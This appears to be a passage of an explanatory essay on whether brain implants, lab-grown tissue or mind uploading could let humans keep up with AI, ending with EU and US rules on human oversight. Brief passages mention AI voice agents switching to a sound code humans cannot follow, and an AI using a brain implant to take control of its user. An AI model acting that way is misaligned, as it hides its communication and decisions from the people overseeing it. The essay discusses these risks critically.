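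Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it. An implant writes by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations improved a person's control of a robotic arm. Other devices treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease by detecting abnormal activity and responding with stimulation. These treatments are valuable, but none of them conveys facts or ideas to the patient.

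Attempts to restore sight show how hard it is to send even ordinary sensations to the brain. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that everyone who had received an electrode implant in the eye was still legally blind, and that the main companies behind the approach had gone out of business. Neuralink plans to stimulate the brain directly. It has put a visual implant into a blind cat, but lists its human trial as upcoming.

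### Ten bits per second

A faster link would help people keep up only if they had more to send. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure how much people have to send, in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits distinguish 1,024 options (two multiplied by itself ten times). Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, or about 10 bits.

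The calculation starts from an expert who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character adds only about one bit on average, compared with five or six if the dozens of keys on a keyboard were all equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Expert typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters. How hard they hit the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

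Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, which takes 65 bits to specify. One champion needed about 5.5 seconds to study it, a rate of 11.8 bits per second before the solving began. Memory contests give similar results:

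| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, measured in 17 languages | 39 |

The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think much faster than they can speak "the Musk illusion". People think one thought at a time, but because they could turn to any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, all of them seem to be present at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits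 per second.

### How well the estimate holds up

The best-known criticism is that the figure leaves out unconscious control of the body. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei expected a "vastly higher" rate if one included the signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Sauerbrei and a colleague later published this objection, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. It is a good objection to calling 10 bits per second the speed of human behaviour in general, but it gives little support to Musk's proposal. A superintelligent partner would need a person's judgement or goals, not their sense of balance, and Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

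The number also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second counted by its sounds, but about 13 counted by its words. This explains why speaking and listening have such different entries in the table. "Ten" is better understood as "between five and fifty". The uncertainty matters little here, since a home internet connection carries millions of times more than the highest of these figures.

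A more serious gap is that the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang points out that they do not rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that an implant could reach. The speedcubing result counts against this, because the competitor isn't using the hands to express anything while studying the cube. However, learning an arrangement of coloured squares is a different task from forming an idea, so the two may happen at different speeds.

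Researchers could help determine whether the implant or the user's thinking limits writing speed by asking users to copy a text and then write one of their own. The copying speed would show how fast the implant can transmit text. If better implants made copying faster but original writing stayed equally slow, then thinking would be the limit.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, accepts that people make decisions at 10 to 50 bits per second but thinks the figure misses most of what makes life worth living. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog, so each decision is worth one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but the game would no longer be fun.

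Angle has a product to sell, but he is right about this. He also explains why an implant can need to be fast even when its user makes decisions slowly. A speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. Similarly, more electrodes can make an implant more accurate without giving its user more to say.

A low bit rate doesn't make human decisions unimportant either. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options. A person deciding whether to launch a product or sign a treaty may send just one bit, but it could be the most valuable one in the project. The time goes into working out which answer to give.

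### What a perfect link would save

Suppose a manager thinks about an AI's proposal for ten minutes and then types a decision in one minute. An implant that transmitted the decision instantly would cut the total from 11 minutes to 10, or by about 9 per cent. No improvement to the link could save more, because the manager would still need ten minutes to think. Human review limits software projects in the same way under Amdahl's law. If the AI needs only a second for its own work, it still spends nearly all its time waiting for the manager.

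A better link seems likely to help more when the thinking is quick. For example, typing a 17-word correction to an AI agent takes 20 seconds at the average speed of 51 words a minute. If the person knew the whole message after two seconds of thought, a perfect link would cut the total time from 22 seconds to two.

But 17 words contain about 85 characters, or 85 bits at one bit per character. At 10 bits per second, a person needs 8.5 seconds to form the message, not two. Saying it aloud at 160 words a minute takes about 6.4 seconds, so speech already keeps up with thought. The implant could save a slow typist some time, but dictating into a microphone would save nearly as much without brain surgery.

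The same problem arises when information passes from the AI to the person. An implant that delivered a long report all at once would help only if the person could understand it all at once. Xie and Alanwar note that comprehension suffers when people read faster than 28 to 45 bits per second.

Software can also reduce how much the person has to send. Jiang expects real gains from implants that predict the next word or action and let the user accept it. An AI could go further and write an entire plan for its user to approve with a single "yes". Communication would then seem extremely fast because the AI had supplied the content. To contribute more than approval, the user would have to read the plan and think about it, which would take as long as it does without an implant. As AI gets better at guessing what people mean, they also have less need for a fast link to explain it.

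Jiang adds that the more of the brain an implant reads, the more the user has to check. The implant has to distinguish words the user wants to send from words they silently read, consider saying, or decide not to say. An implant that transmitted everything could easily send a remark the user had just decided not to make. One that requires confirmation has to wait for the user again.

### A better connection to the same brain

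The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the eye already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. People can use the internet without an implant, so healthy people would have little reason to risk infection or bleeding to get one.

Musk was complaining about output, and the eye only takes information in, so its speed doesn't answer him. But Bostrom's more general point does apply. He argued that extra input would hardly speed up thinking or learning unless the brain's machinery for understanding it improved too. That machinery includes most of the brain, so anyone who could build a replacement would already have human-level AI and could run it outside the skull.

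Bostrom also doubted that implants could transfer ideas directly, because brains have no shared format like the ones computers use to exchange files. Each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, so the pattern that means "inflation" in one person's brain will probably mean nothing in another's. An implant would have to learn a separate translation for every user.

Existing implants translate neural activity into movement and speech. Their developers can ask a patient to attempt a known word, record the neural activity, and train software to connect the two. Jiang cites systems that have also reconstructed some of the meaning of sentences people heard or imagined, so translating thoughts isn't hopeless. Translating an original scientific idea will be harder, because nobody can give the software the correct translation in advance.

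In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, Serruya compares humans with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, so they can take in and send out information at about the same rate, but their brains work very differently. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," he writes. On this view, humans are more capable because of what happens between input and output.

The comparison shows that a fast connection isn't enough to make a mind more intelligent, though a better connection can still be useful. Xie and Alanwar mention Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up using a keyboard of symbols to communicate. The keyboard let him express things that a bonobo's voice could not, but it didn't give him a human mind. An implant could do something similar for a person, particularly one who cannot speak. But Serruya's conclusion applies to keeping up with a superintelligence, because a human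 with an implant would still have a human brain.

### How long an advantage would last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence threatens human survival, don't expect implants to let people keep up with AI, even if the implants make people think faster. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses. Someone might eventually build a cyborg horse that could keep up with a racing car, but nobody could have done so with the technology of 1908, when the Model T went on sale, even with a 20-year head start.

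The analogy is about which technology arrives first, and recent progress supports it. Neuralink is still testing an implant that lets paralysed people use a computer, while AI agents already write code faster than people can review it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that progress on implants might speed up AI. If scientists started to understand how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-finished results before anyone could upgrade a human.

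The analogy works less well for a person's choice of goals. The car replaced the horse's power, but the owner still decided where to go. A brain implant would not help a person choose goals, just as making the owner run faster would not have helped him choose a destination.

niplav puts the timing problem in terms of multiplication. If an implant makes people twice as fast or intelligent, the benefit disappears once the AI has also improved by a factor of two. More generally, if AI ability doubles every T months, a one-time improvement in human ability by a factor of k delays the moment when people fall behind by

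T × log₂(k) months

The models in the TasteVal benchmark have been doubling their efficiency at AI research about every three months. At that rate, each doubling of human ability would offset only three months of AI progress, so a tenfold improvement would offset ten months and a hundredfold improvement 20. Efficiency at AI research is only a rough guide to ability, but the calculation shows why even a spectacular implant would not help for long.

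The calculation assumes a one-time gain. If implants also doubled human ability every three months, people could keep up indefinitely. But a new implant may require an operation, while a computer upgrade can take minutes, and the speed of thought would limit the benefit of a faster link long before the need for surgery did. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that nature seems to have set a speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass.

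The researcher Carl Shulman reached a similar estimate from the pace of AI development. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he wrote that the available enhancements would not let people keep up with human-level AI "for more than a few weeks or months". By then AI would be rapidly improving AI while brains stayed much the same, so a combined human and AI would be "basically" an AI system. He also thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thinking rather than communication. His estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it is consistent with a small gain and a short doubling time.

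A brain implant doesn't make the human harder to leave out, because the AI can also run on computers without an implant, and a competitor can use it that way. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents talked in English until each had confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a sound code that no human listener could follow. A person with an implant might be able to receive such a code, but would still have to understand it at the speed of a human brain.

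### What implants could contribute without keeping up

The best reply to these objections is that people don't need to match AI's speed for implants to be useful. Shulman thinks enhancement would have to add value mainly through better early decisions, such as how to make the first human-level AI systems safe. A good decision could keep its value after the people who made it had fallen behind AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also support enhancing human intelligence, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger even if they could never compete with a superintelligence.

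This reply avoids the problem of speed, but implants may not be ready in time. niplav suggests that implants might let people hold 11 items in mind instead of seven, which could well improve difficult decisions. But today's trials aim to restore abilities that patients have lost. Shulman doubts that implants can greatly enhance adults, because much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is developing. If the crucial decisions about AI come in the next few years, people with ordinary brains will almost certainly make them.

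Shulman's more original suggestion is to use implants to establish trust. If American and Chinese leaders could verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty, they might reach an agreement that would otherwise fail. Verification would take only a few reliable bits of information. But the device would have to distinguish a firm intention from a passing thought, which is the difficulty Jiang describes, and both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

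Implants might also give AI richer information about what people want. Hyperdimensional argues that much human knowledge is tacit (people use it but can't write it down), and that an AI with enough brain data might express a user's wishes better than the user can. niplav considers a system in which the AI presents possible outcomes and learns how desirable each one is from a person's reactions. Pugnet hopes that AI could learn human values this way instead of inferring them from what people write and do.

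It is unclear how much brain data would add, because someone's first reaction to an outcome may be a prejudice they would reject after thinking about it. In 2017, The Conversation published a reply to Musk that asked how a machine connected to a brain would identify which human biases to ignore. Researchers could test Pugnet's idea by training one model on people's words and choices, and another on the same data plus their brain signals. It would be useful to compare how well the two models predict the decisions that people still endorse a month later.

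Shulman sees little need for a direct link, because an AI that is trying to help will understand ordinary speech, and nobody should give an AI they don't trust the power to read from and write to their brains. niplav warns that an AI that could write to the brain by stimulating neurons might take control of its user, who would remain connected and go on approving its decisions without any real say in them.

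An implant that only reads brain signals would avoid this danger, although the AI would still learn a lot about human psychology from it. Developers could also record the signals in advance and train a model on them, so the AI would never have to wait for a human brain. But the people who supplied the recordings would have no more control over the model's later decisions than the writers whose books it was trained on.

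## Uploading and artificial extensions of the brain

The brain implants now in trials connect a person to a computer but leave the brain as it was. More ambitious proposals would add artificial or living tissue to the brain, or move the mind to a computer altogether. If one of them worked, human ability would no longer stay fixed while AI improved, and the second premise of Yampolskiy's argument would no longer hold.

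### An artificial piece of cortex

An exocortex is an artificial extension that processes information in the same way as the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe how a person might gradually move into one:

1. Surgeons connect the device to the cortex, probably through millions of links. The natural bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves has 200 to 250 million, and cutting it leaves two minds with separate attention.
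2. The device joins the brain's competition for attention. Each area of cortex weighs rival interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas tip the balance, so that the whole cortex tends to settle on the same object.
3. The brain and the device learn what each other's signals mean. This takes at least days and more likely months or years.
4. Memories spread into the device. The brain already moves long-term memories from one region to another without the person noticing.
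5. As the brain ages and dies, the device takes over its work, until the person exists only there.

The plan assumes that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, so that engineers need to copy only one. Some evidence supports this. When researchers rerouted visual signals in young animals to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Adults have also learned to see, to a limited extent, through a display that stimulates the tongue. These experiments show that cortex adapts to unfamiliar input, but they do not show that it would accept an electronic device as more cortex. The last step also requires replacements for every part of the brain outside the cortex.

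In 2012, the hardware was far from ready. Sotala and Valpola cite an implant with 96 electrodes, about a ten-thousandth of even one million connections. The closest example of a working exocortex in their paper is an experiment in which rats learned to adjust their motor cortex output using feedback that electrodes delivered to their visual cortex. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a later proposal, suggests training an artificial neural network to predict and write brain activity. It was written by non-neuroscientists, who call it highly speculative.

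An exocortex has a clear advantage over a link to a separate AI: it doesn't add a second party with its own goals. But it can compete for attention only if it runs at the same speed as the cortex. A device that reached its interpretation a thousand times faster would have to either wait for the neurons or determine the outcome without them.

### Lab-grown brain tissue

Another way to enlarge a brain is to add living tissue. Researchers can grow small pieces of brain tissue, called brain organoids, from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares three ways to augment the brain: with organoids, with an implant, or with both.

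| Addition | Limit on processing capacity | Risk to identity | Limit on authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | None | None | Set by the natural brain |
| Organoids | None | Grows with their size | None |
| Both | None | Lower than with organoids alone | None |

The last column contains the most useful idea, a limit on how much consent a person can give. Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically the user's only if the processing that makes it valid happens in the user's brain. Let B be the brain's capacity and F the information that has to pass between the brain and the machine. The amount of consent a person can give is some function g(B, F), which rises with both. But F cannot exceed B, because the brain has to handle everything it exchanges with the machine. Consent therefore cannot exceed g(B, B), however powerful the machine is. This is the bottleneck argument applied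 to the single task of endorsing decisions.

Adding brain tissue raises B, and therefore the consent ceiling. Suppose a natural brain counts as 1 and keeping up with AI requires 100. A person could add 99 units of tissue, or 49.5 of tissue and 49.5 of machine. The combination poses less risk to identity because it uses half as much added tissue, but the machine half does not raise the consent ceiling. As AI improves, a person who wants to consent to everything done on their behalf needs more and more tissue, which increases the risk that Kitamura calls "controlled".

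Much else in the comparison follows from Kitamura's assumptions. Kitamura assumes sufficiently advanced engineering, so capacity has no limit, and counts only the identity risk from tissue, so implants carry none. A person whose implant did nearly all the thinking might disagree about the identity risk. Living tissue is also slow. Extra neurons might let someone consider more at once, but they would presumably fire no faster than existing ones.

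*Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice whose cortex grew from human-derived cells. Researchers developed the mice to study brain diseases. The work is impressive, but giving a healthy adult extra cortex that improves their thinking is a much harder problem.

### Whole brain emulation

The most radical route is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a particular person's brain as a computer program. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary left out. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none, because it reproduces the causes of behaviour inside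 the brain.

Making one takes three stages:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show each synapse, the junction between two neurons. Software traces the neurons and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain.
2. Modelling. Researchers work out how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and how its connections change with experience.
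3. Running. A computer applies these rules to the scanned wiring and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026) estimates that scanning one with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 years of microscope time. A newer method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. With faster optics, this method might cut the time to 16,000 years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes.

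Scanning is a problem of scale, but nobody knows how to model the way connections in the brain change. Most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form lasting memories. Researchers can't watch synapses change because the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. djbinder suspects that slightly wrong rules for these changes would act like long-term use of a drug, leaving a recognisable person with an altered personality. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also considers building and validating working models the main obstacle now, ahead of collecting data.

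| Animal | Largest map at the level of synapses | Most advanced or largest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | Basic movement, no learning |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord, 166,000 neurons | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Whole cortex, almost 10 million neurons |
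| Human | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 | 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of real speed |

The fruit fly figure comes from Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons*. Dueweke (2025) describes the mouse simulation, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and included 26 billion synapses. The human-sized simulation, from 2024, needed 14,000 graphics chips. It had as many neurons as a person, but it did not emulate anyone's brain because nobody had a map of a person's synapses to put into it.

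The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses the late 2040s and tens of billions of dollars, with an error of 20 to 50 years. AI could shorten this greatly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion, and AI can take over proofreading. But neurons still take months to mature in a dish, and tissue takes weeks to prepare. djbinder therefore expects emulation to need at least about a year after artificial general intelligence arrives, even with its help, which would leave the first upload behind AI from the start.

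### McConaghy's scenario

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy thinks uploading will come too late and proposes to reach the same destination through implants. He sets out the plan in a slide talk, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and in a 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A user connects their brain to a silicon processor that is much weaker than the brain. The brain's constant feedback trains the processor to share the user's goals.
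2. As the connection improves, the processor grows to a tenth of the brain's power, then half, then parity. It comes to feel like part of the user, as a bicycle does to a cyclist.
3. The processor goes on growing, to twice, ten times and finally a thousand times the brain's power.
4. At 90, with the body about to die, the user disconnects the biological brain, which McConaghy likens to clipping a fingernail. The patterns of thought on the silicon side carry on.

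At McConaghy's third step, the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the computing power, and the slide reads "Remember, it's all still you!" McConaghy means the story to be hopeful. It matches Yampolskiy's argument up to the removal of the brain, but the two disagree about whether the person survives.

The plan depends on the brain training the processor well enough in the early years. If conscious thought runs at about ten bits per second, the brain's deliberate corrections stay near that rate while the processor's activity grows a thousandfold. The user later relies on what the processor learned when it was much weaker. McConaghy concedes that the silicon part may come to feel more like a child than like oneself, and that it would claim to be the user whether or not it was. His interviewer, Jim Rutt, pointed out that a hostile AI would make the same claim, and would have direct access to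 the user's neurons.

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from tools such as a calculator, which does the arithmetic without making its user better at it. A processor that does nearly all of someone's thinking could feel like part of them and still be a tool in this sense.

Rutt also asked whether AIs with no human attached would outpace linked human-AI pairs. McConaghy acknowledged the risk and called it an open question. He hopes that people's control of most resources will give them a head start. That is reasonable for the early stages, but people could equally hand control of those resources to an unlinked AI.

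### Survival or replacement

Yampolskiy claims that the brain's ability stays constant. He grants in a footnote that uploading or genetic enhancement may solve that problem, but says it would replace humanity with "a different species of Homo". In the main text he calls digitising humanity a dead end and quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who warned in 2000 about people downloading themselves into robots. Joy doubted that the result would be "ourselves or even human", and thought that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

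Joy's phrase raises two questions, and the footnote answers only one. If everyone alive became an upload and survived the process, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nobody would have died. Someone who cares about their own survival, or their family's, needs to know whether the upload is the same person as the original.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI may end the person who does it. She says this depends on what a person is, which is still unsettled, so anyone who merges is risking their life on a theory that may be wrong. Replacing the brain gradually may not remove the danger, because the enhanced mind could end up too different from the original to count as its continuation.

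Most of the disagreement comes from two theories of what it takes for a person to survive. According to the first, a person survives as long as their psychology continues, meaning that later memories, intentions and character grow out of earlier ones in the right way. According to the second, a person survives only as long as enough of the same living brain does.

| Procedure | If psychology matters | If the brain matters |
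|---|---|---|
| Replace neurons one by one with artificial ones that do the same job | The person survives | The person dies at some point before the last neuron goes |
| Grow a machine beside the brain, then disconnect the brain | The person survives if their memories and character have moved into the machine | The person dies |
| Scan and destroy the brain, then run the emulation | The person survives, or on some versions survives only if there is a single copy | The person dies |

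The "single copy" condition addresses the case of two uploads of one person. Both could remember the same childhood, but they would soon lead different lives, so they can't both be that person. IEET's *Substrate Independence 101* supports an intermediate view that requires the processes making up the mind to keep affecting one another without interruption. Gradual replacement can meet this requirement, but scanning a dead brain does not.

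McConaghy's plan is riskier than it looks, even if psychology is all that matters. Adding a large processor beside a brain doesn't move anything out of the brain. After decades of use, the processor might hold a great deal of information about its user and still lack the user's memory of a particular summer at the age of seven. Sotala and Valpola at least suggest how memories could be transferred, whereas McConaghy relies mostly on the brain and processor working closely together for a long time.

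Researchers could test this before any clipping. They could temporarily block signals from the biological brain and ask the machine part about events that it had never recorded and the user had never discussed. They could also give it difficult choices, then reconnect the brain and ask whether the person endorsed its answers. A machine part that invented its memories, like the model trained on a diary, would fail on either theory. Passing would satisfy the first theory but leave the question open under the second, because a perfect copy would also pass.

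### Whether an upload would keep up

The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that to match the speed and capacity of machines, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing it gradually or by scanning the brain and then enhancing the result. The usual argument for this is that a program can run faster than a brain and exist in many copies.

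djbinder's estimates are discouraging about speed. An emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. It has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, the calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds. Running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds, so the practical limit is about five times, which leaves 20.

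Such an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. At top speed, that is $8,000 per hour of human thought, compared with around $200 for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. These rough figures are based on existing chips and a detailed model of the neuron. A simpler model that still captured the person could be far cheaper, but nobody knows whether one exists, particularly one that captures how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years.

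Thinking faster would shorten the delay a human causes. The earlier software project still took 10.1 hours with an AI 1,000 times faster. An upload thinking at five times human speed would cut that to about 2.1 hours. The AI alone would need 0.1 hours, so removing the upload would still make the work about 21 times faster. If AI ability doubles every three months, a fivefold increase in the upload's speed would offset about seven months of AI progress, and a thousandfold increase about 30 months. A faster copy of the same mind also has the same abilities, so it would make the same mistakes sooner.

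A hundred uploaded copies of a good reviewer could inspect a hundred times as much code, which would clear the backlog at the company whose output outgrew its reviewers. But copying would not shorten the time one mind takes to read each piece of code. Copies are also poor at correcting one another because, like similar forecasters, they tend to make the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of copies reduces the error variance by at most 10 per cent.

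Still, uploads can change in ways that brains cannot. Sotala and Valpola cite Carl Shulman's argument that uploads willing to let others copy, alter and delete them would make rapid experiments possible. Engineers could try a thousand modifications, keep the best and start again. This is the most serious challenge to the premise that human ability stays the same, because the gains could accumulate instead of coming once. djbinder doubts that such modifications would go well, since small chemical changes already alter people's personalities and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change.

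### What competition would select

If such experiments succeeded, they would create a different difficulty, which the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed decades ago. A human mind in a computer would still have the mental equipment of an animal that had to find food and recognise faces. To stay competitive with minds designed for computers, it would have to replace that equipment piece by piece with something more efficient, and by the time it caught up it would hardly be human.

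Competition among uploads would push in the same direction. Sotala and Valpola consider a worker who is a tenth of a percentage point more effective than the next best and doesn't mind being copied. Every employer in the field might choose copies of that worker, which could lead to millions of copies of one person and none of the runner-up. Uploads that care about preserving their identity would be at a disadvantage against uploads that don't, and might become rare.

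Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a scenario in which uploads begin by handing particular skills, such as arithmetic, to specialised programs that do them better. As the programs improve and begin to exchange results in standard formats, it becomes efficient to hand over more. Eventually an upload has outsourced everything it used to do for itself. The economy still produces complicated and intelligent work, but it may no longer contain anyone who experiences anything. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast.

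In Bostrom's scenario, the bottleneck argument applies to one skill after another within a single mind. His uploads discard themselves gradually, perhaps without ever making a decision that looks like choosing to die, whereas McConaghy's user discards the brain in one step at the end of life.

Both Moravec's and Bostrom's versions of the argument assume that uploads can't escape competition. An upload with a secure place to run and no need to earn a living could indefinitely keep human traits such as slow arithmetic and a fondness for faces. Bostrom argued that protecting such minds in the long run would require a single authority that could stop competitors from gaining an advantage by giving up what others wanted to keep.

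## Laws that require a human decision

Some ordinary laws already require a person to take part in a decision or to be able to overrule a machine, which is a smaller-scale attempt at Bostrom's single authority. The last step of the bottleneck argument, that a human who adds nothing will drop out of the decision, is a prediction about who will have the right to decide. People often hold that right without being good at the subject.

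### Contribution and authority

A patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends. Shareholders can vote out directors who understand the business far better than they do, and voters can remove a finance minister with a doctorate in economics. These people have the right to decide even when they have less skill than the experts. The patient decides because it is the patient's body, the shareholders because they own the company, and the voters because they have to live under the government.

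Authority, the right to make a decision that others must respect, doesn't depend on how much someone contributes to the decision. A hospital's best diagnostician can't order a patient to have surgery. The patient decides, even if they contributed nothing to the diagnosis. A better AI reduces what people contribute, but they keep their authority until somebody changes who has it.

Yampolskiy's argument applies best to employees. An employer gives a code reviewer the power to reject changes and can take it back when the reviews are no longer worth the salary. Nobody has that authority over a patient or an electorate. To take the decision away from them, someone would have to change the law, ignore it, or persuade them to give up the decision.

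Human authority also causes more delay the more often people use it. A developer who approves every change delays every job, whereas an annual shareholder vote causes almost no delay. Competition should therefore put much more pressure on people to give up approving individual decisions than to give up choosing a general direction. The drawback of deciding rarely is that the machine makes every decision in between.

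### What European law demands

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rule on human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
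- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The overseer doesn't have to approve each output, so this requirement is weaker than having a human in the loop. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas could lead to someone being detained.

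The requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias is probably the weakest on the list. Training of this kind did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from the planted errors.

*Annex III* of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list, but a team of agents writing ordinary business software is not. The high-risk rules also cover AI in certain regulated products. The Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes.

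None of these duties applies yet, so there is no evidence about how well Article 14 works. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A minister welcomed the changes as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in the official announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The delay did not change the overseer's powers, but it shows that lawmakers feel competitive pressure too.

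The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, is already in force. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law specifically permits, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision.

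An Article 14 overseer usually depends for a salary on the organisation that uses the AI. The right in Article 22 belongs instead to the person affected, who has a strong reason to use it after an unfair refusal. This right is closer to a patient's authority, but it only gets a human to look at the case, and that human usually works for the organisation too.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have a clerk confirm every score and then claim that a human made the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In that case, Article 22 applies to the score even if a person at the bank makes the final decision.

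The Spanish data protection authority has also tried to distinguish real human involvement from token involvement. According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, a person's participation must be active and meaningful. One of the authority's tests is whether the person has the power to change the decision.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a first compromise text among member states had dropped the change. But the Council of the European Union's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the subject and discussed whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract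 when a human could have made it. In October, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had agreed on a position but the European Parliament had not, so the old Article 22 still applied.

### The American rule on the use of force

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

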